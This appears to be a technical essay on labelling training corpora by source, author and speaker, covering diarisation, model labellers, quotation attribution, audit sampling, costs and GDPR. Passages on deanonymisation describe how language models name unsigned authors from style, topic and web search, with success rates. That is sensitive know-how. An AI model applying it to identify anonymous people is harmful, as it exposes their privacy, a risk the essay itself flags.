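Pyannote sometimes assigned a few short segments to a speaker who didn't exist. To correct this, the team discarded any voice with less than 5% of an episode's speaking time. After that, 37% of the diarised episodes had one speaker and 39% had two. The rule also removes real people who speak only briefly, such as a caller who talks for less than ninety seconds in an episode with thirty minutes of speech.

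Whitlock and Aune are now labelled speaker 1 and speaker 2, so their names have to be found in the text. A name-recognition program searched the show's description, the episode's description and the first 350 words of the transcript for people with a first and last name. A classifier then used the surrounding words to label each person as a host, a guest or neither. "I'm Dana Whitlock, and with me is Peter Aune" makes both people easy to classify. If Whitlock also mentions the prime minister by name, the classifier should label that person "neither".

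To train the classifier, the team had three people label each of 2,000 names. The classifier was right 88% of the time on a held-out test set, whereas always answering "host" would have been right for only 43% of the labelled names. It mistakenly labelled the actor Ryan Reynolds a host because he appeared in a common podcast advertisement.

Finally, a simple rule matches the host's name to the first voice that says it. This works if Whitlock introduces herself, but if an announcer opens the episode with "Here is your host, Dana Whitlock", the rule labels the announcer's voice as hers. The 88% applies only to the decision about a name's role, so it doesn't reflect these errors or those from diarisation.

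The classifier found the name of at least one host or guest in 49% of the 1.1 million episodes. In many of the others, the hosts give only a first name or don't introduce themselves at all. The team chose the diarised episodes at random, so about 180,000 of them, a sixth of the corpus, should have both separate voices and at least one name.

Single-speaker episodes avoid most of these problems. *SPARC* (2026), a dataset for testing whether software can recognise a person from transcripts, takes only such episodes from the podcast corpus, so it contains no conversation.

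### How often diarisation is wrong

The standard measure is the diarisation error rate. It is the time in which a system misses speech, detects speech where there is none or assigns speech to the wrong person, divided by the total speaking time.

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested current systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and online video. A commercial service from the makers of pyannote had the lowest error rate, 11.2%, and the best open-source system, DiariZen, had 13.3%. The commercial service's error rate was 6.6% on English but 14.3% on Spanish, and the free version of pyannote had 11.5% on English but 28.8% on Japanese. In *Bengali-Loop* (2026), the free version of pyannote was the best of three systems on Bengali but still had an error rate of 40.08%.

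Most of the systems had lower error rates on recordings with five or more speakers than on recordings with two, but this probably has little to do with the number of people. Most of the two-speaker recordings were phone calls in five languages, while almost all the large-group audio came from English-language video with little overlapping speech. *SDBench* (2025) also reports that error rates vary widely between datasets, so a single average is a poor predictor of the error rate on a new corpus.

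The overall error rate often overstates the problem for labelling text. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that missed speech was the most common error. The missed pieces were mostly at the edges of turns and lasted about a third of a second on average, which is about one word at normal speaking speed. Speaker confusion does more harm because it can attribute a whole sentence to the wrong person.

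*Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (Kwon, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports these errors separately. Its system labels speech live. On a standard set of web videos, the error rate was 6.76%, of which 2.41 points were speaker confusion. In an hour of speech, that much confusion puts the wrong name on 87 seconds, or about 220 words out of 9,000. On DIHARD III, a set of much harder recordings, the error rate was 24.31%, but only 6.92 points were confusion. Another 9.5 points were unavoidable for a system that can name only one speaker at a time, because people in those recordings often talk over each other.

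In another respect the error rate is too optimistic, because it barely reflects whether a system finds the right number of people. An older method that Kwon and colleagues tested had an error rate of 7.40% on the web videos, almost as low as their own system's, but its speaker count was off by 63%, compared with 16% for theirs. This was mostly because the older method split one person into several, which labels statements by the same person as if they came from different people. The opposite error, a merge, could put Whitlock's question and Aune's answer under one name, and the training data would then show one person asking whether the bridge is safe and answering herself.

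A corpus builder would therefore do better to measure the share of words attributed to the wrong speaker. *Indic DiarBench* (2026), a set of test recordings in 22 Indian languages, uses both this measure and the time-based one.

### Larger speech collections

The amount of transcribed speech has grown faster than the amount labelled by speaker. The Common Pile includes Whisper transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video. Whisper doesn't separate speakers, so the natural label is the channel. Emilia, a speech dataset of 101,000 hours, has no speaker labels either.

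*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts of about 172,000 hours of American religious radio from July 2025. They contain over 60 million lines, each with a speaker label. About 5.1% of the words are wrong, compared with a difference of 2.6% between two human transcribers. The labels are valid only within a single fifteen-minute recording, so they don't link a preacher's appearances across recordings. Users can't link them by comparing voices either, because copyright kept the team from releasing the audio.

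The 5,049-hour podcast corpus in *Natural Voices* (Du, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. Linking a voice across recordings is a separate task, and the available tests are small. One test, in *eDIAR* (2026), uses 29 hours of audio in which each speaker takes part in six sessions.

Parliamentary recordings could provide speech labelled by speaker. *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (2025) aligns about 6,000 hours of recordings from four parliaments with the official transcripts, and *ParCzech4Speech* (Stankov, Kopp and Bojar, 2025) does the same for up to 2,695 hours from the Czech parliament. Each member's voice therefore comes with a verified name. A program could compare these voices with the unnamed ones in a news broadcast and identify members of parliament even when nobody introduces them.

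Companies that build speech products have more audio. *SoulX-Podcast* (2025), a model that generates spoken conversations, was trained on about 300,000 hours of conversation and a million hours of monologue, with a speaker token before each utterance. The supplier behind *OleSpeech-IV* (2025) offers more than 200,000 hours of English with machine transcripts and 40,000 hours with transcripts made and checked by people. Even these amounts are modest as text. At about 10,000 tokens per hour, the rate for the YouTube transcripts, 1.3 million hours would produce 13 billion tokens, fewer than Stack Exchange has.

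### Whose words the records contain

Nearly everyone in these collections wrote or spoke for an audience. People say far more at home or at work, but little of it is recorded with their names. Lanzendörfer and colleagues used data that include about 99 hours of phone calls and 18.7 hours of English business meetings, and the meetings followed a scenario that researchers had written.

Within public speech, some groups appear much more than others. Religion is the most common category in the podcast corpus, and most episodes in that category are recorded Christian sermons. *RadioTalk* (Beeferman, Brannon and Roy, 2019) transcribed 284,000 hours of American talk radio and estimated that women spoke 27.8% of the turns and telephone callers 10%. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) uses 169,463 speeches from the German federal parliament to study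 gender, and around 71% of the speakers were men. Governing parties can also dominate, as in *ParliaBench* (2025), where Conservatives gave 59% of the British speeches and Labour members 24%.

Labelling adds its own bias because it works best on people who speak clearly and give their full names. In the religious radio corpus, the word error rate was 3.87% for sermons and 7.55% for conversations with callers. The podcast method identifies professional hosts more easily than guests who are called only by their first names.

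If these were the only sources with speaker labels, a model might learn to associate labels with formal speech. Including labelled forum posts would weaken that association. Forum posts have biases too, since Stack Exchange and GitHub mostly cover technical subjects, but the writing is informal.

### Records that show rank

Parliamentary records are the best source of labels for a speaker's office. The full set of German speeches in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* runs from 1949 to 2022, and only 15 of its 274,598 speeches lack a role label.

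| Role | Speeches |
| --- | --- |
| Member of parliament | 185,009 |
| Presidium, which chairs the sittings | 34,392 |
| Secretary of state | 28,547 |
| Minister | 19,892 |
| Guest | 5,184 |
| Chancellor | 1,559 |

More recent transcripts from the same parliament list each speaker's name, party group and role in separate fields. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) uses these fields for 2015 to 2025. *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024) records whether someone spoke as chair or as a member and whether their party was in government at the time. Court transcripts distinguish judges from lawyers and witnesses.

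Some informal sources also mark a speaker's role. GitHub shows a badge beside comments by a project's owner. RadioTalk labels voices as studio or telephone, which roughly separates hosts from callers, although a program inferred these labels from the sound. In chat channels, system messages announce who has become an operator, a user who can remove others.

Standard cleaning often deletes the passages in which rank matters most. Kandpal and colleagues removed system messages from the Ubuntu logs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* leaves out procedural remarks and everything the chair said, which makes sense for a study of political opinion. But when a chair tells a minister to sit down and the minister does, the record shows an instruction, the office of the person who gave it and the response. The presidium gave one in eight of the German speeches. A corpus meant to teach a model about authority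 should therefore go back to the original records and keep these passages.

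## Labels assigned by a model

Archives with good recorded labels hold only a small fraction of the text in a web corpus. For the rest, a model can infer labels from the text itself. Models sort documents by type well and match most quotations in novels to the right character, but they can usually identify who wrote an unsigned text only if that person has published a lot online.

### Sorting documents by type

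A large model could label any web page, but running it on billions of them would be very expensive. The usual solution is distillation, in which the large model labels a sample and a small model learns to reproduce those labels, then labels the rest.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used distillation to build WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats are close to source types and include news articles, personal blogs, comment sections and audio transcripts. The team gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, each page's address and text with a lettered list of categories. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter, so a page might count as 70% news article and 30% press release. Two small models with 140 million parameters each, one for topics and one for formats, then learned to match these probabilities. The small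 models trained first on a million pages labelled by a smaller model than Llama 405B, then on 80,000 labelled by Llama 405B itself. The team then used the trained models to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

On held-out pages, the small models chose the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. In the hardest format category, they agreed 80.5% of the time. The test left out pages on which the large model was less than 75% confident, which removed about a fifth of pages from the format test. It also measures only agreement with the large model, so if both models label a press release as news, the small model's answer is scored as correct.

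*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) applies distillation to all 23.6 billion documents in the 24-trillion-token Essential-Web corpus. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled 104.6 million pages in 12 categories, such as subject, document type and reasoning depth. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned from a sample of these labels. Shortening the smaller model's average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it ten times faster, and leaving out the instructions, which it no longer needed after training, made it another 1.4 times faster. Labelling the corpus took 512 GPUs about a week, which is around 90,000 GPU-hours, or 3.8 GPU-hours per million documents.

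The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of documents on which two labellers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of pages and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. On random pages, the small model's κ against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.71, just below its teacher's 0.74. It reached 0.88 on document types borrowed from WebOrganizer, but only 0.27 on identifying text-extraction errors. The scoring was lenient because each labeller could give two answers per category, and one match counted as agreement.

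One check relied on human judgment instead of another model's output. People chose a set of websites that were almost entirely about mathematics, and the small model labelled 97.6% of the pages on those sites as mathematics, compared with 0.52% of the whole sample.

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer family of labellers that covers more properties. Its model with 4 billion parameters has labelled over three billion documents on 18 properties, using about 10 GPU-hours per million documents. None of the properties records the author or speaker. But most of the computing time goes into reading the document, so a short field for the type of source would probably add little to it.

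Document labels like these are too coarse for a page with several speakers. Under WebOrganizer's instructions, the model chooses the most prominent format, so it would label the whole Newsrelay page a news article, including rivet77's comment. Some categories also depend on facts that may not be in the text. A "knowledge article", for example, has to come from a moderated platform or a reputable source. If the model doesn't recognise the address, it must judge mostly by how reputable the writing sounds.

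### Matching quotations to speakers

Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) tested a system for matching quotations to their speakers in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, using more than 35,000 quotations from 22 classic English novels. An existing tool first finds the mentions of each character, including pronouns, and groups the ones that refer to the same person. A neural network then reads a window of 2,000 tokens and represents each quotation and each mention as a list of numbers. The system scores every quotation against every mention in the window and picks the best match. If the best match is a pronoun such as "she", the system gets the character's name from the earlier grouping.

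Previous systems of this kind scored one quotation at a time. Scoring all the quotations in a window together raised accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% and cut the time per novel from 10.8 seconds to 0.43. Llama 3 8B, a general language model, took between 400 and 2,800 seconds and was less accurate. These times exclude finding and grouping the mentions.

| How the text introduces the speaker | Invented example | Michel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B |
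| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By name | "The bridge is safe," said Aune. | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| By pronoun or description | "The bridge is safe," the minister said. | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Not at all | "Is it safe?" "It is." | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| All quotations | | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The test supplied a list of each novel's characters and left out anyone mentioned fewer than ten times. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary web page. Michel and colleagues also tested their system without a list on the openings of 90 other books, where it scored 77.5 out of 100, against 68.1 for the standard tool. This score measures how well a system groups quotations by speaker, so the gap between 94.5 and 77.5 is not due only to removing the list.

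The full process also takes much more GPU time than document labelling. Each 2,000-token opening took 5.5 seconds on an older GPU. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 760,000 GPU-hours, about 200 times as much per token as the Essential-Web labels. Newer hardware and larger batches would reduce the difference, and a corpus builder could skip pages without quotation marks.

News articles add another difficulty, because journalists often attribute statements without quoting them. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to find every sourced statement in 34 articles. Students had found 557, and a journalism researcher reviewed their work. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 76.6% of the statements and named the right source for about 80% of those, so only about 61% of all the statements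 would be labelled with the right source. Today's models are far stronger, so I would treat 61% as a lower bound.

Some of the errors came from ambiguity about who the source is. If someone leaks an email in which an executive makes a claim, the executive wrote the claim, but the leaker gave it to the journalist. With early versions of the instructions, the models named the executive, while the researchers wanted the anonymous leaker. A training corpus would need to label both, with the executive as the speaker and the leaker as the person who supplied the document.

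Neither test covers turns that ran together during text extraction. On the cleaned Newsrelay page, rivet77's comment has no quotation marks, so a system that looks for quotations would miss it. A model would first have to detect that "I inspected that bridge for ten years" is an odd thing for the reporter to write, so going back to the HTML is more reliable.

### Naming an unsigned author

In April 2026, several people reported online that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified them by name from a few paragraphs of their unpublished writing. For one of them, the model gave the right name in at least 90% of attempts one day and about 15% the next. Some people who tried to repeat the experiment got somebody else's name. These reports can't establish a success rate, because people whose attempts fail have less reason to post about them.

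In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

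The model's success at identifying a writer depends heavily on how much that person has written. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same Reddit community over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. The team also asked the model to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. The model also did better on longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories.

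These results depend on content as well as style. On public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 80% of the time when reviewers cited their own work and 17% of the time when they didn't. Another test used 34 research papers to measure how often the topic alone was enough to identify an author. Given five keywords and asked who works on the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked for the author. Much of the evidence also remained after another model rewrote Reddit comments to disguise their style, with Opus 5.5's accuracy falling from 16.8% to 10.4%.

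A corpus builder could keep only the confident answers. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. This filter would leave most documents without an author label, and the labels would go mainly to people already well represented in the training data. Naming people who chose to write anonymously would also raise serious privacy problems.

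Distillation is unlikely to make it cheap to identify authors by their style. A small model can learn to recognise 24 page formats from a sample, but it can't learn the style of an author whose work isn't in the sample. It could instead compare documents and group those written by the same person, without naming anyone. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested this in ten languages with small open models. Given one document and 21,808 candidates, the best model ranked another document by the same author in its top five only 25.8% of the time.

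The best model looks much better on the same benchmark's yes-or-no test of whether two documents have the same author. It can be set to misclassify 7.6% of matching pairs and 7.6% of non-matching pairs. But at that rate, comparing one document with 21,808 others would produce about 1,660 false matches, far too many for grouping a web corpus by author.

Even large models have trouble identifying who wrote a short quotation. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with reasoning switched off, named the author of only about 25–27% of isolated quotations. Accuracy rose with the author's fame. Among equally famous authors, it was higher for White authors and for men, so labels made this way would be missing more often for everyone else.

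Telling whether a person or a model wrote a text is much easier. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents. They cite an estimate that 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 are AI-generated. A "written by a model" label could therefore correct many bylines, and distillation should work well because there are only a few possible answers. Human text that a model has edited is harder to classify, and the right label isn't always clear.

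### Text written to order

A model can also write a document with the labels included. Someone could ask it for an interview in which a bridge inspector warns a transport minister, with the speaker's name before each turn. They could then ask for a second version in which a passer-by gives the same warning in the same words, so that only the speaker and the minister's response differ. Pairs like this isolate the effect of the speaker, and natural text rarely contains them.

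The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the writing model follows its instructions. If the passer-by starts citing inspection reports, the label still names the passer-by, but the words are ones the other character would say. A second model could check for this, but it would bring back some of the errors of inferred labels.

Lack of variety is a bigger problem, because a single model may write every speaker in a conversation. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models, and Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Claude's news articles, for instance, the people quoted tend to speak in polished, aphoristic lines. A model trained on too much of this dialogue could wrongly learn that ministers and bridge inspectors differ only in their job titles.

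Asking a model to imitate real people helps only if it is familiar with them. The same team had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the community. Opus 5.5 then tried to identify the target from each imitation. It succeeded at least once for 45% of the users it was very familiar with and could identify from their real comments, and for none of the 149 users it was unfamiliar with and could not identify that way. The successes show only that Opus 5.5 could identify the targets of its own imitations, which may not resemble the real people very closely.

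Synthetic text also can't supply a real source's track record. If an invented water authority is right in 80% of its documents, either someone chose that rate or the model that wrote them happened to produce it. A model trained on such text could learn that labels can be associated with reliability, but not whether a real water authority is reliable.

### What an inferred label can add

There is a basic objection to inferring labels from text: the label can't contain anything about the source that the text doesn't already reveal. Let *T* be the full text, *L* the label and *S* some fact about the source, such as whether rivet77 really inspected the bridge. If the labeller computes *L* from *T* alone by a fixed procedure, then

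I(*S*; *L* | *T*) = 0

A label assigned by a model adds no information about the source for a perfect predictor that has already read the text. Placed before a comment, the label "bridge inspector" would only preview the words that follow, as a topic label does.

The objection is weaker for real models, which haven't learned everything the labeller has. When Fable 5.2 recognises a reviewer, it relies on what it has learned from that person's other writing. Another model's training data may lack that writing, or include it without a name, so the label can teach the model something new. The label "bridge inspector" doesn't do this, because anyone can infer the job from the comment.

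Labels inferred from style could also teach a model that style is enough to identify a speaker. Data with recorded labels includes real inspectors who write carelessly and impostors who write convincingly. A labeller that goes by style would tend to mislabel both, which removes the examples that would teach a model to be cautious. Desai and colleagues found a clear case of this error when their three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A corpus labelled this way would misattribute Kimi's writing to Claude.

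A labeller can avoid the circularity by using outside evidence, such as a web address, a voice that matches a named recording, or the author's other posts. The gain is small for broad categories. Giving WebOrganizer's classifiers the web address reduced their disagreement with the large model from 7.9% to 6.5% for topics and from 11.1% to 8.2% for formats. The large model had also seen the address, so part of the gain may come from the classifiers copying how it used the address.

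Outside evidence matters more when the label is the speaker's identity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the summary to a model with web search. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in most of the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than most, so the success rate would be lower for typical users.

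The bridge comment shows the difference between the two kinds of labeller. Suppose 100 people post "I inspected that bridge for ten years and I would not drive over it" under various articles, and 40 of them are telling the truth. A labeller that is given only the sentence has to treat all 100 alike. If it labels them all "bridge inspector", 60 of the labels are wrong, and a model trained on the result cannot distinguish them from the 40 correct ones.

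Now suppose another labeller can read each person's earlier posts. These might show that one person has spent six years answering questions about corroded bearings, and that another claimed last month to be a surgeon. If this labeller is right 90% of the time about both honest and dishonest people, it gives the "bridge inspector" label to 36 real inspectors and 6 impostors. The label is now right 86% of the time and provides about half a bit of information about the author that the sentence does not contain.

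Earlier posts can be false too, and a patient impostor could build up a consistent history. A staff list on the bridge authority's website would be better evidence, if rivet77's account links to a real name. The label could also include its basis, to distinguish "says they inspected the bridge" from "listed as an inspector by the bridge authority".

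## Planning a labelled corpus: coverage, errors, cost and legal limits

Suppose a team wants to label a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, using everything from crawl records to a model's predictions. Nearly all of the text could have a source label. Perhaps a sixth could have an author label, and about a twentieth could have a label for each person in a conversation. The computing would cost much less than training a large model on the labelled corpus, and the law on naming people would limit the project more than that cost would.

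### How much text could carry each label

The share of pages that name an author is unknown, so this table relies on guesses. Only the bold rows are calculated, from the rows above them.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tokens in articles and posts that someone could sign | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of those with a name in the markup or a byline | 30% | 50% | 70% |
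| Share of those names that belong to a person (not "admin") | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **Signed articles with an author label** | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| Share of tokens in forum threads and comments | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Share of those where a parser can recover each post | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Threads with a label on each post** | 1.5% | 5% | 12% |
| **All text with an author label** | 6% | 17% | 37% |
| **Tokens with an author label (trillions)** | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

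The 10% estimate for threads has some support. Gao and colleagues list the 50 domains with the most documents in DCLM. Twelve of them, including Stack Overflow, Mumsnet and Physics Forums, are mainly discussion sites, and they supply about a quarter of the documents from the 50. However, the 50 domains make up only about 4% of DCLM, and DCLM overrepresents this kind of text. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* explains that the classifier that selected DCLM's pages was trained partly on text from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" community. For a less selective corpus, 10% therefore seems a reasonable guess.

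A small sample would give a far better estimate than these guesses. The team could draw 2,000 pages at random, open the original HTML and count how many name an author. If 17% did, the 95% confidence interval would be 17% plus or minus about 1.6 percentage points. The count would take a few days and should come before any large purchase of computing time.

Recorded speech adds very little. The two months of podcasts from Litterer and colleagues amount to roughly 9 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the target. A full year at the same rate would supply about 53 billion tokens, or 0.35%, and only about half of the episodes would have a named host or guest. On the central estimate, forum threads and comments would supply 14 times as much text with labelled turns as a year of podcasts.

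### How errors build up

A label that depends on several steps is right only if every step is right. For podcasts, Litterer and colleagues' role classifier was right 88% of the time. They did not measure how often the words had the right voice and call such errors "difficult to quantify", so the 90% used here is an assumption:

0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 0.79

About one label in five would be wrong. Matching the name to a voice is a further step, and if that also worked 90% of the time, accuracy would fall to 71%.

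Multiplying the two accuracies assumes that the errors are unrelated. If poor recordings caused both kinds of error, the same episodes would fail twice, and the two-step accuracy could be as high as 88%. If the errors never fell on the same episode, it would be 78%. The product is close to that worst case, so it is a sensible figure for planning.

Some cases are also harder than the average indicates. Agreement among Litterer and colleagues' annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.77 for an ordinary sample of names but 0.53 for the names on which the first version of the classifier had the lowest confidence. The 88% comes from the ordinary sample. When the classifier has low confidence and people disagree too, the best label is "unknown".

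Suppose a labeller names the speaker of 1,000 turns and gets 790 right. If it marked its 300 least certain turns "unknown" and got 95% of the remaining 700 right, there would be 665 correct labels and 35 false ones. The team would lose 125 correct labels and remove 175 false ones.

That is a good trade because a false label corrupts two people's records. Suppose the claims of Peter Aune, the transport minister, are right 95% of the time and everyone else's are right 60% of the time. His apparent accuracy would be 88% if 21% of the text under his name came from other people, and 93% if 5% did. With an "unknown" label, the model has only the text to use, as it does today.

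A test by Gao and colleagues suggests that marking some data "unknown" does little harm. Their model's average benchmark score was 55.7 without labels and 56.7 with full labels. It was still 56.4 when they kept the labels for only the largest 0.2% of domains and marked the rest, about 58% of the data, "unknown". Each score came from a single training run, but when the team repeated the last tenth of one run on different data, the average varied by only about 0.1. The labels were for domains, so the result may not hold for speaker labels.

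"Unknown" would go mostly to people who are hard to label, such as callers, so a model could learn that unknown speakers are unimportant. To weaken that association, the team could also replace a random tenth of the correct labels with "unknown", including some for ministers and judges.

### An audit procedure

Two models can agree on a wrong label, so people have to compare a sample with the original page or recording. The team could do it like this:

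1. **Divide the labels into groups that are likely to fail in different ways**, such as news bylines, forum posts, parliamentary speeches and podcast voices. Treat each language separately if there is enough text.
2. **Draw 1,000 labels at random from each group, at most one per document.** Give longer passages a proportionally higher chance, so that the result describes tokens and not pages.
3. **Have two people identify the author or speaker without seeing the label.** A third person settles disagreements. "Cannot tell" is an allowed answer, and it counts against the label.
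4. **Calculate the share of correct labels and its confidence interval.** Count the "unknown" labels separately, because a labeller could otherwise look accurate by hardly ever answering.
5. **Keep the group only if the whole interval is above a limit set in advance.** Otherwise, raise the confidence the labeller needs before it gives a name, and draw a new sample.

For an expected accuracy *p* and a margin of error *e*, the sample size for a 95% interval is

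n = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.02, this gives a sample of 864 labels, so 1,000 leaves some room. If 790 of 1,000 podcast labels were right, the confidence interval would run from about 76% to 81%, and the group would fail any reasonable accuracy limit. To be confident of at least 95% accuracy, the team would need about 964 correct labels out of 1,000. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* used 2,017 random documents for its main test, which gives a margin of about 1.3 points at 90% accuracy.

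Checking only one label per document is important because errors in the same document can be correlated. If a program swaps two voices, for example, every turn in that episode is wrong. Suppose the team checked ten turns from each of 100 episodes and the correlation between errors in the same episode was 0.5. The effective sample size of those 1,000 turns would be 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 180.

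A sample of 1,000 labels can miss rare but serious mistakes, such as attributing a racist remark to someone who never made it. Even if the checkers found no such mistakes in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. In a corpus with a billion labelled posts, that would be three million false attributions. The audit therefore needs a separate sample of labels on insults, accusations and confessions.

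If each check takes three minutes, two people need a combined 100 hours per group. Litterer and colleagues paid their annotators about $13 an hour. At that rate, a group would cost about $1,300, and 20 groups would cost only about $26,000, before the time for settling disagreements.

### What the labels would cost

Gao and colleagues spent roughly 1,500 GPU-hours having an 8-billion-parameter model write a topic of two or three words for each document. The model read at most the first 1,024 tokens of each one. They don't report how many tokens the labelled documents contained, but it was probably 144 to 160 billion, because their training run used 160 billion tokens and needed labels for the first 90%. At the same rate, labelling 15 trillion tokens would take about 141,000 to 156,000 GPU-hours.

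Essential-Web's small distilled labeller would take about 56,000 GPU-hours to label 15 trillion tokens, and would produce labels in 12 categories instead of one topic label. Gao and colleagues' method would take less than three times as many GPU-hours, although its model had 16 times as many parameters, because it also asked for very short answers. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, replacing the 32-billion-parameter teacher with a model one sixty-fourth the size made labelling only 3.6 times faster when the answers stayed long. A classification layer that outputs the labels directly, without writing any text, would be 2.7 times faster than the finished system.

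Author labels require the original HTML. At Essential-Web's average of about 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus would have about 15 billion pages. Compressed pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive average about 44 kilobytes, so the team would have to read about 640 terabytes.

| Task | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy web addresses and dates | Almost nothing | The corpus kept them |
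| Recover authors and post boundaries from HTML | 82,000 processor-hours | 50 pages per second per processor core |
| Label document types with a small distilled model | 56,000 GPU-hours | Same speed as for Essential-Web |
| Label topics with an 8-billion-parameter model | 141,000–156,000 GPU-hours | Gao and colleagues labelled 144–160 billion tokens |
| Label document types with the 32-billion-parameter teacher | 2.9 million GPU-hours | Long answers, as in the original instructions |
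| Separate the voices in a year of podcasts | 390,000 GPU-hours | Ten hours of audio per GPU-hour |
| Match quotations to speakers in 1% of the corpus | 114,000 GPU-hours | The speed of the system for novels |

These GPU-hours come from different chips, so the comparisons are rough, but separating podcast voices takes about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours per token as labelling web documents. Separating voices makes sense only if a model learns something from conversations between named people that it doesn't learn from forum threads.

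Labelling a corpus takes the same compute whatever the size of the model trained on it, so it adds a smaller percentage to the training compute of a larger model. For Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, labelling the topics took about as much compute as training, and they call the method impractical. Training their 8-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took 3,905 GPU-hours, so training it on 15 trillion would take about 730,000. The distilled labels would add 8% to that.

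### Author labels are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Its list of identifiers includes names and online identifiers, so a username such as rivet77 can count even if nobody knows the person's legal name. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. If a corpus labels someone's opinion about a bridge with their username, both the username and the opinion are therefore likely to be personal data, even if the person posted the comment publicly.

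A developer needs a legal basis for using such data. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so most rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The developer needs a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Necessity is the difficult condition for author labels, because the developer doesn't need a bridge inspector's name if the label "bridge inspector" would teach a model as much.

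The Board's suggested safeguards include replacing names with invented ones and preventing anyone from combining data through individual identifiers. Grouping text by author combines data in this way. The opinion leaves room for an exception if developers present evidence that they reasonably need to gather different data about one person.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed Meta to train on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. One point in Meta's favour was that the data would not contain clear identifiers such as users' names or email addresses. A developer who labels a corpus with author names could not use that defence.

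Replacing names with codes solves less than it seems to. The table shows four ways to label the comment under the bridge article.

| Label | What it connects | What could still identify the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rivet77 | All posts under that name, perhaps on several sites | The username itself |
| A fixed random code | All of the person's posts in the corpus | The key to the codes, or the posts taken together |
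| "Poster 3" | Posts in one thread | A web search for the exact words |
| "Commenter" | Nothing | A web search for the exact words |

Labelling a person's text with a fixed code preserves their track record, but it also links their text into a profile. The author-grouped corpus from Soni and colleagues contains no names, yet their experiments show how much grouped text reveals. They trained models to estimate bloggers' ages from their posts, with a median of about 1,200 words per person. The estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ages when the model read each post separately and they averaged the results, and 0.92 when it read a person's posts together. In their earlier position paper, Soni and colleagues warn that someone could use such models to target the people in the training data without their knowledge. Lermen and colleagues identified two thirds of a group of forum users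 from anonymised summaries, which points to the same risk.

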